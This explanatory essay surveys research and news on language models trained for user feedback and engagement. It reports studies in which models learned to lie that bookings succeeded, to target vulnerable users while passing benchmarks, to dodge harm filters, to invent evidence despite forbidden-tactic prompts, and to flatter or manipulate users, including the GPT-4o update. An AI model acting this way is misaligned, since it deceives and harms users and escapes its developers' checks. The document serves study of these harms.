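In a private chat, a language model can adapt to one person instead of a crowd. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their method makes replies rated good more likely and those rated bad less likely, without needing two replies to the same message. They repeated the cycle of chatting, rating and training several times.

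The model learned a different kind of harmful behavior in each of four settings. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When a travel-booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded. It left out the dangers when users asked for advice about risky actions, and it agreed with political opinions, however extreme. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had safety training.

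This supports the prediction that chatbots trained on users' approval will become sycophantic. But in the booking and advice settings the harm went beyond flattery, because users could not see that a booking had failed, or they rated the advice before any bad consequences arrived.

For the therapy chatbot, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful replies. Each conversation began with a description of the user. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement to do harm, the model learned to give those users that encouragement while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It could identify these users even when the description did not call them gullible.

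The result confirms a difference between public and private writing. In the contest for likes, a majority of 20 readers chose the winner, so a taste shared by 2 percent of readers would almost never have decided a vote. Each user rates a chatbot separately, so it can serve a rare taste without losing anyone else's approval. The harm is then easy to miss because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with vulnerable users.

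Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behavior. On two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before training. The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users had the same scores as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

The main objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote instructions that made certain simulated users reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how many real people would behave that way. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give similar ratings. That possibility seemed less hypothetical after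 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. When researchers tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The experiments therefore leave untested the predictions that, over long horizons, clickbait should fade and attempts to change readers should become more worthwhile.

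### Safeguards that moved the harm elsewhere

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But its benchmark scores improved, so a developer who relied on them might have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This fits the prediction that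 harms a developer's checks miss will grow more than harms the checks catch.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested more safeguards on newer models. They built their main task from records of London criminal trials between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and another the juror. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify. The reward was how far the juror's belief moved toward conviction over three exchanges. Because this reward measured persuasion rather than engagement, the results bear on the predictions only indirectly.

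The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, argued to a juror who began with a 10 percent belief in conviction. It shifted that belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. The larger Qwen3-8B started at 0.37 and reached the same level. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Models trained on the trials also invented more claims when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

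Unlike El and Zou, Wei and colleagues checked whether the audience rewarded misconduct. In 8,800 exchanges, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift in belief, after accounting for differences between trials and prompts. Some legitimate tactics, including logical argument, were also in this group. In this study, a well-rewarded harm grew far more than the 50 percent the prediction requires. But invention was already common before training, so the result doesn't show that the rarest harms grow most.

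The researchers then compared several safeguards:

- Describing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced misconduct at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning showed that they could identify the forbidden tactics and used them anyway.
- Training on honest examples before the persuasion training also wore off, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat better behaved.
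- Training the models to recognize invented claims made them almost perfect at it and barely changed how much misconduct they used.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct cut the number of kinds per trial by about 55 percent.
- Combining that penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's honest examples cut it by 72 percent for the smaller model and 60 percent for the larger one.

The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. The average shift in belief they produced grew by about 27 percent during training. Without the penalty, it grew by about 75 percent for the smaller model and 130 percent for the larger one. Honest examples recovered some of this loss, mostly for the larger model.

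The penalty worked better against coercion, such as threats or false claims of authority, than against distortion, which includes invented evidence. This may be partly because the penalty applies only once for each kind of misconduct in a trial, so a prosecutor who has invented one piece of evidence gets no further penalty for inventing five others. Penalizing every invented claim would remove this loophole.

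Wei and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the juror, the judge that imposed the penalties and the auditor that measured the remaining misconduct. If the model consistently misses certain fabrications, training would favor them and the audit would not count them. The results support the prediction that training against a harm reduces it, but a different auditor would have to check whether harms the model missed increased instead.

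Developers can also weigh engagement and harm against each other in one objective. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports that more engaging *New York Times* articles also tended to be more polarizing. It describes a language model tuned on both measures, and a publisher can adjust how much each one counts. This method addresses only the harm that the publisher chooses to measure, as with the penalties in the trial experiment.

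### How well simulated readers predict real ones

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to paid participants and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. They kept the answers of the 38 participants who passed attention checks. These participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9 percent of the time.

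The close match is encouraging but covers only sales. The researchers did not show people any campaign speeches or social media posts, including the posts behind the 188.6 percent figure. They also treated the 925 choices as independent, although each product received about 19 of them. If choices about the same product correlate at 0.1, the test statistic falls from 3.8 to about 2.3, which is still significant but much weaker evidence. Participants who read a false claim about a phone case never received the case, so the test could not show whether misleading pitches would lead to returns and bad reviews.

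Evidence from real platforms raises more doubt. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They asked four language models to rank answers to the same question by popularity. Claude's rankings had an average correlation of 0.18 with the real votes, and the other three models' correlations were between −0.13 and 0. When asked to pick the most popular of four answers, the models were right 8 to 16 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

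Models that tried to write more popular answers added claims, evidence and explicit reasoning, but people voted more for answers with emotion and memorable phrasing. If GPT-4o-mini shares the models' preference when it simulates a reader, training on its choices could over-reward figures, including invented ones, and under-reward emotion. A model trained on real likes might then invent fewer statistics than Qwen did and write angrier posts.

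Forced choices made by people may also differ from platform votes. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to choose between AI-written and real answers. The ordinary AI answers won 60 percent of the comparisons, despite their heavy use of explicit reasoning. People may reward care and completeness more when they compare two texts side by side than when they scroll.

Dong and colleagues asked models which of two comments had more likes, and GPT-4.1 was right 82 percent of the time when it saw the video's context and five examples. Some of this success came from superficial clues. A smaller Portuguese model, BERTimbau, was right for 88 percent of random pairs but only 49 percent, or chance level, when the two comments had similar lengths. A text generator trained against such a predictor could raise its score by changing the length of its comments without making them more appealing.

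Developers could train a reward model on recorded reactions instead of simulating readers. *KARMA* (2026) does this with signals such as upvotes on social media, and warns that they may reflect the biases of a particular platform or group of users. Recorded reactions would still let researchers compare likes with replies, which none of the experiments on simulated readers did.

That comparison need not take much computing. El and Zou's main experiments, which covered two models, three tasks, two training methods and two audiences, took about 75 hours on single GPUs. Other researchers could repeat each run several times to measure chance variation, add a copy of the model trained on randomly chosen drafts, and let the simulated readers reply to posts or ignore them.

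## Text generators tuned on the reactions of live audiences

Meta and OpenAI have trained language models on real users' recorded reactions and then tested the models on live audiences. No experiment with simulated readers could stand in for so many people, who were also free to ignore what they read. But both companies mostly measured whether people reacted more, so there is much we don't know about the writing itself.

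### Adverts trained on clicks

Facebook's advertising tool includes a language model that suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of an advert. Meta's delivery system then favors the versions that do best. The first model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten adverts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

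The click data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts with the same image and target audience, so any difference in click rate pointed to the text. The researchers assembled about 7 million pairs of texts, with at least 2,000 views of each text, and trained a reward model to predict which of the two had the higher click rate. If the reward model gives two texts the scores r₁ and r₂, its estimate of the probability that the first does better is

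P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, only a little better than chance. But click records are noisy. If two texts had long-run click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent and each got 2,000 views, the worse text would come out ahead by chance about 36 percent of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore match the record in only 64 percent of such pairs. A small advantage over chance is still useful, because training applies it to every advert the language model writes.

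Meta trained the writer to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's own text and y is the rewrite. The KL term again penalizes drift from the starting model, and the last term penalizes long rewrites, which the model otherwise tended to produce. Even with both penalties, the model learned to exploit the reward. Its score rose reliably during training, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. This is probably the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured with an artificial audience. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing among saved versions of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

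From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. Click rates were 6.7 percent higher for advertisers with AdLlama, or roughly 33 clicks per thousand views instead of 31. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 percent for the increase, so training on clicks probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad versions. Meta's system favors the best versions, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

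The test did not measure honesty or tone. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts for little besides clicks, and they suggest adding measures of creativity and of how well the text follows the tone an advertiser requests. They regard purchases as the real goal but found purchase data too sparse to train on. An exaggerated claim that attracted clicks but lost sales would therefore look like a success.

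In El and Zou's simulation, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in every run. AdLlama had two restraints their models lacked. It learned in a single round from adverts people had written, and an advertiser had to approve each text before anyone saw it. Advertisers have less reason to reject a flattering exaggeration than a false price. Meta could check for such exaggeration fairly easily by having reviewers compare a sample of the test's 640,000 versions with the advertisers' originals and count the added claims.

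### A chatbot trained on hearts

Meta has also trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million live prompts.

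| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase means only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but the writing became visibly more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The safety score fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, and it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. These flaws would make it a weak defense against sycophancy, although the researchers did not report whether the chatbot agreed more readily with false or harmful ideas.

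Although hearts had predicted that people would keep using the chatbot, training on hearts taught it to end conversations early. People often give a heart to close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had earned hearts twice as often as the average reply. The chatbots trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions, and the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

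### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A similar signal caused OpenAI much more trouble. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly.

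OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

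An invented example shows how a reward can lose influence over a model while remaining part of its training. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs-up reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Ten percent of the original model's drafts are flattering, and the developer trains the model with a drift penalty of β = 0.05.

| Weight on the thumbs-up reward | Candid reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Flattering replies after training |
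|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 20% |

At a weight of 0.2, the candid reply still scores higher, but flattery is about eleven times as common as it would be under the primary reward alone. OpenAI had tested each of its changes individually, and each had looked beneficial. The company had also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Its account does not separate the effects of these changes from that of the thumbs-up signal.

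Before the update's release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than these doubts. None of the tests that the company required before a release measured sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe that live test in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner, because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations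 going and to praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

So OpenAI used reactions twice, first to train the candidates and then to choose among them. Krueger and colleagues found that the second step can favor systems that change their users, even when training looks only at immediate reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The report makes that explanation seem incomplete, because HH did well both on thumbs-up ratings and on whether users came back the next day, which is a longer-term signal.

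This counts against the prediction that tricks will fade once a reward includes return visits, though not decisively, because neither account gives the length of the live test or the size of the increase. ChatGPT's most vocal users also disliked HH from the start, and OpenAI decided within a weekend to withdraw it. The company went back to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

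Users' choices had shaped GPT-4o since before its launch in 2024, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* article that a blog reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained the model on those choices. Early versions with a lot of this training hardly improved on tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models side by side. One person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe. Training a model on which replies people prefer can evidently also teach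 it to flatter them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, which OpenAI and some experts consider an open question. But an average rating probably wouldn't reveal the problem. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which it equated to about 560,000 people. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to harm a much larger minority, 2 percent, with no change in its benchmark scores.

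### What a return visit shows

That same month, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

That inference is doubtful for people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who did so and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Participants valued a listener who was always available and did not judge them, but they also described becoming dependent and hearing only their own side confirmed. Some kept going back despite these worries because they could not afford therapy or did not want to burden their friends. Eighteen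 volunteers are too few to show how common this is, but people in their position may return only because they lack other support.

Daily use remained a target at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the *Journal* article that Low reposted. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review.

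A small group of users remained strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, still used it every day. Some of them complained that the newer model lacked GPT-4o's warmth.

More evidence may come from courts or regulators. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records might show how much more often people returned to HH, and for how long.

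### How highly people rate harmful agreement

OpenAI's live test compared whole versions of a model, so it could not show how much of HH's appeal came from agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied agreement by itself. They first gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

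The models came from seven developers, so ChatGPT's user ratings cannot be the only cause. Training on the preferences of paid raters may also reward agreement.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either defended or criticized what they had done. Those whose chatbot defended them felt 25 percent more in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

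This comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot to treat the participant's behavior as unjustified, and people might just dislike being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After trying unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent of 500 participants most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging chatbot tended to say it gave the most objective advice. If a developer trained one model for everybody by majority vote, a majority of this size would be enough to favor agreement, even though 45 percent of people preferred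 something else.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day. People with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, so they showed no sign of tiring of flattery on that measure. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social contact than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory, but a company that tracked only ratings and return visits could not detect it.

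### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did this.

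The audit cannot show that training on engagement caused the behavior. Developers may have asked for it in the chatbots' instructions, or the models may have learned it from romantic fiction. To test whether the behavior kept people talking, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies modeled on those in the audit, and participants could then leave or go on talking.

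| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds stayed | Negative reactions among those who wrote again |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | not coded |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 4% |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 33% |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 11% |
| It complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 6% |
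| It pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 21% |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the ordinary farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain why. People stayed for the "one more thing" out of curiosity. Under every tactic, anger helped explain why people wrote more messages but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because many wrote a quick rebuke and left. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go. Many others answered politely, apparently to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

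If a chatbot were rewarded for each further message, all of these replies would raise its reward, including the rebukes. A reward based on longer-term use might discourage some of the tactics. In a final experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. This fits the prediction that provocation will fade when return visits are rewarded, though the experiment measured what people said they would do. The promise of "one more thing" might persist even then, because it kept people in the conversation longest and annoyed them least.

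### Outrage in public, flattery in private

Flattery and outrage can be hard to separate. If the audience alone determined what a trained model writes, the same objective should produce outrage before a crowd and flattery in private. The GPT-4o update seems to confirm the private half of this prediction, but OpenAI also listed "fueling anger" among the update's faults. When a user is furious with a relative, a reply that agrees with the user may also make the anger worse. Similarly, attacking a partisan crowd's opponents is a way of pleasing the crowd.

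Companion apps are a clearer exception, because people there were angry with the chatbot itself. These apps treated an angry reply as a success, as X's reply predictor did on a public platform. Meta's chatbot also talked with people in private, but training on heart reactions made it cheerful and too quick to say goodbye. The reaction a developer counts may therefore matter more than the size of the audience, although these systems differ in many other ways.

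There is less evidence from live audiences about writing for crowds. AdLlama's adverts appeared in public feeds, but Meta rewarded the model for clicks and did not measure the adverts' tone. The people who ran the 550 TikTok accounts with AI-generated protest videos presumably kept making whatever did well, which is selection by people rather than training. Protest is a natural subject for outrage, but a fake protest may also attract viewers because it is moving or looks extraordinary. The number of accounts does not show which mattered.

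In studies of human writing, words about opponents drew more reactions in some settings and positive words did in others, so there is reason to expect either outrage or positive posts from AI. A program that pays for views or reactions will pay as much for a sentimental picture of a rescued dog as for an insult if both draw the same response. Outrage should dominate AI-made posts only where the audience reacts to it more, or where the platform gives a high weight to the reactions it provokes.

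A company could separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the reward signal by training four copies of one model. Two would write public posts, one rewarded for likes and the other for replies. Two would chat in private, one rewarded for hearts and the other for further messages. If the audience matters more, the two public copies should behave alike, and so should the two private ones. If the signal matters more, the copies rewarded for replies and further messages should both learn to provoke, and those rewarded for likes and hearts should both learn to please.

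## Language models as feed rankers and as users of social platforms

A language model does not behave neutrally on social platforms even before it is trained on engagement. It has learned from human text, some of it about what gets attention online, and its developer has usually trained it to be helpful and to avoid abuse.

### Ten posts out of a hundred

In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as feed rankers. In each trial, a model read 100 human-written posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and picked ten. It saw only the posts' text, with no like counts, author names or information about the reader.

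The researchers tried six instructions. The neutral one was "Rank these posts". The others asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, get the most likes, shares and comments, inform people, or start a debate. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, platform and instruction, for a total of 5,400 rankings. The table compares the chosen posts with the posts on offer, averaged across models and platforms.

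| Instruction | Change in polarization score (scale 0 to 1) | Change in share of posts about news and social issues |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | +0.23 | +25 points |
| Neutral | +0.21 | +22 points |
| Engaging | +0.16 | +17 points |
| Informative | +0.15 | +13 points |
| General | +0.05 | +4 points |
| Popular | about 0 | −1 point |

Pagan and colleagues report a preference for polarized posts under every instruction. Their averages support this for five of the six instructions, though the effect of the "general" instruction disappears on X. The result for the neutral instruction is the most surprising, because that instruction included no request for engagement or debate.

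However, the average polarization scores on the three platforms (0.45, 0.80 and 0.82) nearly match the shares of posts about news and social issues (45, 78 and 82 percent). The researchers used the same kind of classifier to score polarization and to assign topics, so the score may mostly reflect whether a post is about public affairs. In that case, a dry report on a budget vote would count as polarized. It is safer to conclude that the models filled feeds with posts about public affairs at the expense of posts about daily life.

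The toxicity result doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a separate classifier. The posts on offer had an average toxicity score of about 0.13. Posts chosen under the engaging instruction averaged 0.095 higher, and those chosen under the informative one averaged 0.087 lower. The increase under the engaging instruction was 0.138 for Claude, 0.120 for Gemini, and only 0.028 for GPT-4o Mini.

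None of these models had been trained on the platforms' reactions for this task. They had apparently learned from text that toxic posts get attention, and one word in the instruction was enough to make them act on it. A developer measuring the effect of engagement training therefore needs to give the trained and untrained models the same prompt. If the trained model is told to seek engagement and the untrained one gets a neutral prompt, the developer would mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the training.

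The ranking results also don't measure how often these models would write toxic posts, because a model that refuses to write an insult may still recommend one.

On X, the models' selections also raised the share of posts by left-leaning authors by about 9 percentage points, although right-leaning authors were more common in the sample. Under the engaging instruction, the share by right-leaning authors rose slightly instead. The X sample came from only 279 authors, so a few prolific accounts could have had a large influence.

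These biases could already affect human readers. Pagan and colleagues note that Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that X's AI model, Grok, would take over ranking. By November it was also ordering the "Following" feed, so auditors can no longer assume this feed is chronological. Bluesky has launched Attie, a feed builder that runs on Claude. But real rankers can use reaction counts and each reader's history, which might strengthen or weaken the biases in the audit.

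### Toxic accounts on Chirper

Chirper.ai resembles X, except that all its users are language agents. Each agent has a memory of its past actions, and most have a backstory that sets their personality. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analyzed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

About 31 percent of the agents published at least one toxic post. These "toxic" agents got more engagement per post than the others, by 0.20 standard deviations. If engagement followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen toxic agent would get more engagement per post than a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 56 percent of the time. Yet 80 percent of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20 percent got far more on their toxic posts.

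The definition of a toxic account may explain the apparent contradiction. Suppose that every agent's posts each have a 1 in 200 chance of being toxic. An agent with 10 posts then has a 5 percent chance of being labeled toxic, and an agent with 500 posts has a 92 percent chance. Busy accounts probably also have more followers, so they could attract more engagement even if toxicity didn't help them. The comparison within each account avoids this problem and is better evidence. But Hashemi and Macy added views to likes and comments, so a post that many agents saw and ignored would still count as engaging.

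The uneven split could matter for training. Suppose that a toxic post gets one fewer reaction than a non-toxic post on each of four accounts, and ten more on a fifth. A reward averaged over the five accounts would be 1.2 reactions per post higher for toxic posts, even though most of the accounts do better without them.

Humans were the seventh most popular topic on Chirper, and "#KillAllHumans" was the main hashtag in toxic posts about them. Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one again. Agents that were first told to consider the possible harm were 43 percent less willing. This result covers only stated intentions, and in the persuasion experiments by Wei and colleagues, the benefit of a similar instruction faded as training continued.

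### Votes that carried little information

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where agents post, comment and vote while people watch, opened in January 2026. By February 2 it had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). The agents fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it as a checklist, which determines most of what they do there.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Votes were only weakly related to content. The correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was 0.06. Of the comments, 97.3 percent had no upvotes, and the agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on them. A developer who used these votes as a reward would be training a model mostly on noise.

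Researchers disagree about whether the agents responded to votes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's posts before and after its most upvoted one. For 71 percent of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched the agent's stated persona less well, which the paper interprets as drift caused by reward. But agents' activity was moving away from their personas in any case. On February 9, a craze for creating tokens also produced 356,389 nearly identical posts, 96 percent of that day's total. Such posts fit hardly any agent's persona, so an agent that joined in after its most upvoted post would seem to have drifted even if the votes had no effect on it.

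Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a stricter test. They divided each agent's history into blocks of posts and, within a block, found the average meaning of the 30 percent with the highest scores and the 30 percent with the lowest. They then measured whether the next block moved toward the first and away from the second:

adaptation = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)]

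Here d is the distance between two average meanings, and a positive result means the agent followed the votes. The results centered on zero and looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes. More than half of Moltbook's posts have no upvotes, so the high and low groups must often have been arbitrary. The test could therefore have missed weak learning, but it is still more convincing than the before-and-after comparison, which had no shuffled baseline.

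The agents responded much more clearly to instructions. Moltbook had long encouraged them to upvote good posts, with little effect. Around March 1, it made upvoting a step in the checklist, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. In the same revision, it told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the agents' flattering tone to the underlying models, because it persisted through all six rule changes they studied. Some sycophancy is therefore present before any training on a platform's reactions.

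Open hostility was less common than other harms. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 3.1 percent of posts and comments as toxic, 17.3 percent as manipulative and 7.2 percent as malicious, a category that includes scams. These figures are rough because the researchers extended labels from about 44,000 posts to 2.5 million items based on similarity of meaning. Feng and colleagues also found less anger than on Reddit. Conflict did spread within threads, however. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7 percent of comments were hostile too, compared with 3.6 percent otherwise. A developer who measured only insults before and after training would miss most of the harm in this baseline.

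People may be responsible for some of the agents' apparent behavior on Moltbook. Anyone with the right access key could post as an agent, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), and some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Agents that promoted scams may also have been following their owners' instructions.

### Five hundred simulated Americans

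Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, asked whether the problems people blame on engagement algorithms can develop on a platform without one. They used GPT-4o mini to simulate 500 users based on respondents to an American election survey. The users could write posts about the news, repost others' posts and follow one another.

A few users ended up with most of the followers and reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one user has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. More partisan users also tended to have slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

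Larooij and Törnberg's simulation used a simple form of engagement-based ranking, although they describe the results as arising without recommendation algorithms. Half of each user's timeline came from accounts the user did not follow, and the simulation favored posts with many reposts. Their chronological version is a better test because it filled those places with the newest posts instead. Inequality fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, so ranking had caused much of it but not all. The link between partisanship and influence became stronger, and the researchers suggest that this is because extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

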